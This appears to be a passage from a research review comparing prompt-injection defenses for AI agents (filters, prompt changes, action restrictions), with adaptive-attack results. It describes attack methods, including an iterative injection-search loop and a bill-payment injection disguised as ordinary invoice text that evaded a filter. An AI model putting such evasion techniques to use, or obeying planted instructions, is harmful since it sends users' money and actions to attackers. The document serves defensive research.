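Spotlighting, the repeated request and MELON were not built from attacks, but that did not help them. Each defense was tested on about 80 cases, and these three differed from Meta-SecAlign by a few cases at most. PIGuard did best, but the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their remaining protection if operators tuned them to raise fewer false alarms. In these tests, the attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't.

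In the human contest, participants attacked the same task with and without each defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 percent of submissions succeeded with no defense and 43.7 percent with Spotlighting. On Grok 4, the success rate fell from 10.9 to 2.7 percent with Spotlighting. With MELON, it fell on five of six models, in one case from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. Participants varied in skill and chose how often to try each challenge, so the increase on Gemini doesn't prove that Spotlighting made the agent weaker. But in these figures, only MELON seems to give much protection.

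### People and automated attackers

Automated search can miss attacks that people find. On 29 scenarios that both the search and human contestants tried, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could attempt each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

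Automated attackers have since improved. Wallace and colleagues took environments from a 2025 red-teaming contest and had GPT-Red write new attacks to replace the human-written ones. GPT-Red's average success rate was substantially higher than the contestants', though Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't show it is better than people in every setting.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks from a similar contest now succeed less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this as a sign that human red-teaming may be reaching its limit. But the figure comes from replaying attacks that people wrote for other models, so this static test doesn't show what the same people could achieve with new attacks.

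Kurakin and colleagues then attacked with a swarm of agents. Each team of agents started with a different strategy, and the agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The goal was to make the model take a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording a health reading when the user had asked to book a tutor. This separates a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its ability to recognize harm. The swarm reliably got models to act on planted instructions, including models that had resisted the contest attacks, and every target became easier to attack as the attacking model improved. Success rates might be lower for harmful goals, and Google's models ran without their external safeguards. Even so, the 2025 results in the table above probably understate what attackers can now do.

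### AutoDojo's low-budget attacker

Most attackers have neither a filter's confidence scores nor 800 tries at each case. AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, simulates someone with far fewer resources. Because this attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, a single planted text has to work on whatever request leads an agent to read it. The search has four steps:

1. Try several existing injections on the defended agent and rank them by the number of user requests they hijack.
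2. Have a language model study the ranking, suggest why some injections worked, and guess what type of defense is present.
3. Have the model write one new injection by revising a successful one, combining two, or trying another style.
4. Test the new injection and add its score to the ranking.

The last three steps repeat six times. A thief could work out the scores by counting the payments that arrive.

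Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five models. The table gives their results on 389 AgentDojo cases for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that was the easiest to attack.

| Defense | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Changes the prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Changes the prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
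| PromptGuard | Filters text | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Restricts actions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Restricts actions | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Restricts actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

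AutoDojo sometimes scores below the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to return a new text, even when an existing one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever was stronger, so the higher of the two scores better reflects what an attacker could achieve.

The rise in attack success against PIGuard from 0 to 28.0 percent shows how filters fail. In one case, an attacker had added text to a bill that a user asked the agent to pay. The fixed attack addressed the assistant directly and told it to send money, so PIGuard deleted those sentences. AutoDojo's version looked like the rest of the bill, with a small fee and an updated account number. No sentence read like a command, so PIGuard let the whole text through and the agent paid the attacker. PIGuard had overfitted to the style of known injections, and the attacker exploited this without knowing that PIGuard was in use.

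Doubling the number of rounds to 12 raised the rate against PIGuard only to 30.8 percent. Giving the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure lowered it to 23.4 percent, because the attacking model then wrote text that passed the filter but was less persuasive to the agent. Nasr and colleagues did much better against the same filter, perhaps partly because they had a larger budget and could tailor an attack to each case, though they also attacked different models.

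AutoDojo succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8 percent of cases even without a defense, which leaves little room to compare defenses. DeepSeek-v4-Pro also resisted most fixed attacks without a defense. With PIGuard, no fixed attacks succeeded, but AutoDojo succeeded in 8.2 percent of cases, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent.

### How restricting actions helps, and what it costs

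The four defenses that did best on GPT-4o-mini all limit what the agent can do. Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into a set of permitted tool calls, then enforces that set with ordinary rules. DRIFT plans the steps in advance and has a language model check departures from the plan. ROPE traces where sensitive details such as account numbers came from and blocks any that came from untrusted text. CaMeL, the main example of security by design, also tracks where data came from.

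AutoDojo shares several authors with ROPE and DRIFT, so only its tests of Progent and CaMeL are independent. Of the four defenses, DRIFT relies most on a model's judgment while the agent is running, and it was the only one against which AutoDojo clearly beat the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini.

The user's wording also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they depend on outside text. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" is fully specified. "Pay the bill in this file" names the action but leaves the amount and the recipient to the file. "Do everything on my to-do list" leaves the action open too. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3 percent of the fully specified cases, 31.1 percent of those with missing details, and 54.2 percent of those that left the action open.

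When the user leaves the action open, the attacker doesn't need to override anything. The planted text can look like another item on the list, so a filter that searches for commands finds nothing unusual. The 54.2 percent figure comes from only 24 cases based on four user requests, but the same order appeared in two of the three task sets in a second benchmark, AgentDyn.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11 percent for all three kinds of request in AgentDojo. However, for many open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT initially permit only tools that read information. This stops the attacker from changing anything, but it also stops the agent from doing what the user wanted unless the defense later allows more.

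Defenses can greatly reduce task completion on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 percent of the ordinary tasks without a defense and 6.7 percent with Progent. The fixed attack still succeeded against Progent in 15.2 percent of cases, a higher rate than that of ordinary task completion. With ROPE, the model completed 43.3 percent of ordinary tasks, and the attack success rate was at most 2.9 percent. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, ROPE lowered the completion rate from 36.7 to 25.0 percent.

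CaMeL also slows agents down and takes work to set up. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 165 seconds per task with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 38.0 percent compared with 57.6 percent without CaMeL. Someone also has to write the policies for each application. For the tests in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), the researchers wrote CaMeL's policies for their own set of actions and decided which fields of each tool result the agent could trust.

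Restrictions work less well when one tool can do almost anything. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use a computer's shell, where a single command can read a file, install a program or send data to a server. They adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to these agents and tested both against fixed attacks on five models. Neither measurably reduced attack success on any model, and Progent raised it from 6.5 to 27.1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Meta-SecAlign, by contrast, cut attack success by 55 percent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 74 percent on a 70-billion-parameter one.

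In this test the defense built from attacks did better, but the results may understate what the restrictions achieved. The scoring rules count an attack as successful if it changed what the agent decided to do, even when the action failed, so commands the defense blocked may count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues also say that their conclusions apply only to their adaptations, not to every version of Progent or CaMeL. Meta-SecAlign had already done well against fixed attacks on AgentDojo before adaptive search broke it.

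### Does reusing attacks add fragility of its own?

These results could mean that any defense that relies on a model to judge text is fragile, whatever the defense's origin. Spotlighting and the filters fit this interpretation, as does the success of output filtering by ordinary code. CounterSteer also fits, because its steering vector comes from injections, yet it stopped most of AutoDojo's attacks on two models. A defense derived from attacks therefore isn't bound to do worse than a filter.

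The other reading is that reusing attacks adds a further weakness. The best evidence for this in language models is DataSentinel, which attackers could evade because it was trained to follow planted instructions.

He and colleagues compared their own defense, AttriGuard, with others by running an adaptive search with 200 queries per case on the same 61 cases for each defense.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
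|---|---|---|
| MELON | 82.0% | not tested |
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | not tested | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |

PromptArmor asks an ordinary language model to remove injections from the text. MELON and AttriGuard both run part of the agent's work a second time, but they treat opposite results as signs of an attack. MELON removes the user's request from the second run and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool call, so it depends on the agent obeying the injection both times. AttriGuard keeps the user's request and rewrites the outside text to weaken its commands. For example, it changes "You should send the report" to "The text says the report should be sent." If the agent no longer makes the tool call, AttriGuard blocks the original one.

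MELON works only if the agent has the flaw that the attacker exploits, while AttriGuard doesn't depend on that flaw. With 500 queries, the attack success rate on Gemini rose to 90.2 percent against MELON and stayed at 6.6 percent against AttriGuard. This suggests that relying on the same flaw as the attacker makes a defense more fragile, even if the defense, like MELON, doesn't reuse an attack technique.

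The difference may be smaller in practice. AttriGuard's developers ran the test themselves and left out requests that leave the whole decision to outside text. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website, which could look like a helpful step in the user's task. A benchmark with more attack goals that look helpful would probably produce more failures.

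The comparisons also differ on which kind of defense is stronger. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign much more often than PIGuard, with attack success rates of 96 and 61 percent. A later study by He and colleagues, using a search adapted from the same attack, found the reverse, with rates of 24.6 percent for Meta-SecAlign and 55.7 percent for PIGuard. The later study's smaller query budget probably doesn't explain the reversal, since half of the successful searches against Meta-SecAlign in the earlier study needed no more than 37 queries. The studies also used different cases and different versions of the search, and either difference could have changed which defense did better.

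No published study appears to have compared defenses of different origins that act through the same channel, with an attacker who could adapt. The shield-prompt study by Chen and colleagues comes closest. It compared text borrowed from attackers with prompt defenses not built from attacks, including warnings, reminders, delimiters and a repeated instruction. The borrowed text did better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it inherited the attacks' fragility, but most of the injections were fixed in advance.

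Researchers could settle much of this by comparing pairs of defensive texts, one taken from an attack and the other written without using any attack examples. The two texts in each pair would have the same length and position in the prompt, and the agent would need to complete ordinary tasks equally well with both. If the same adaptive search broke the attack-derived texts more often, over enough pairs to rule out quirks of wording, that would be good evidence that reusing attacks itself makes a defense easier to break.
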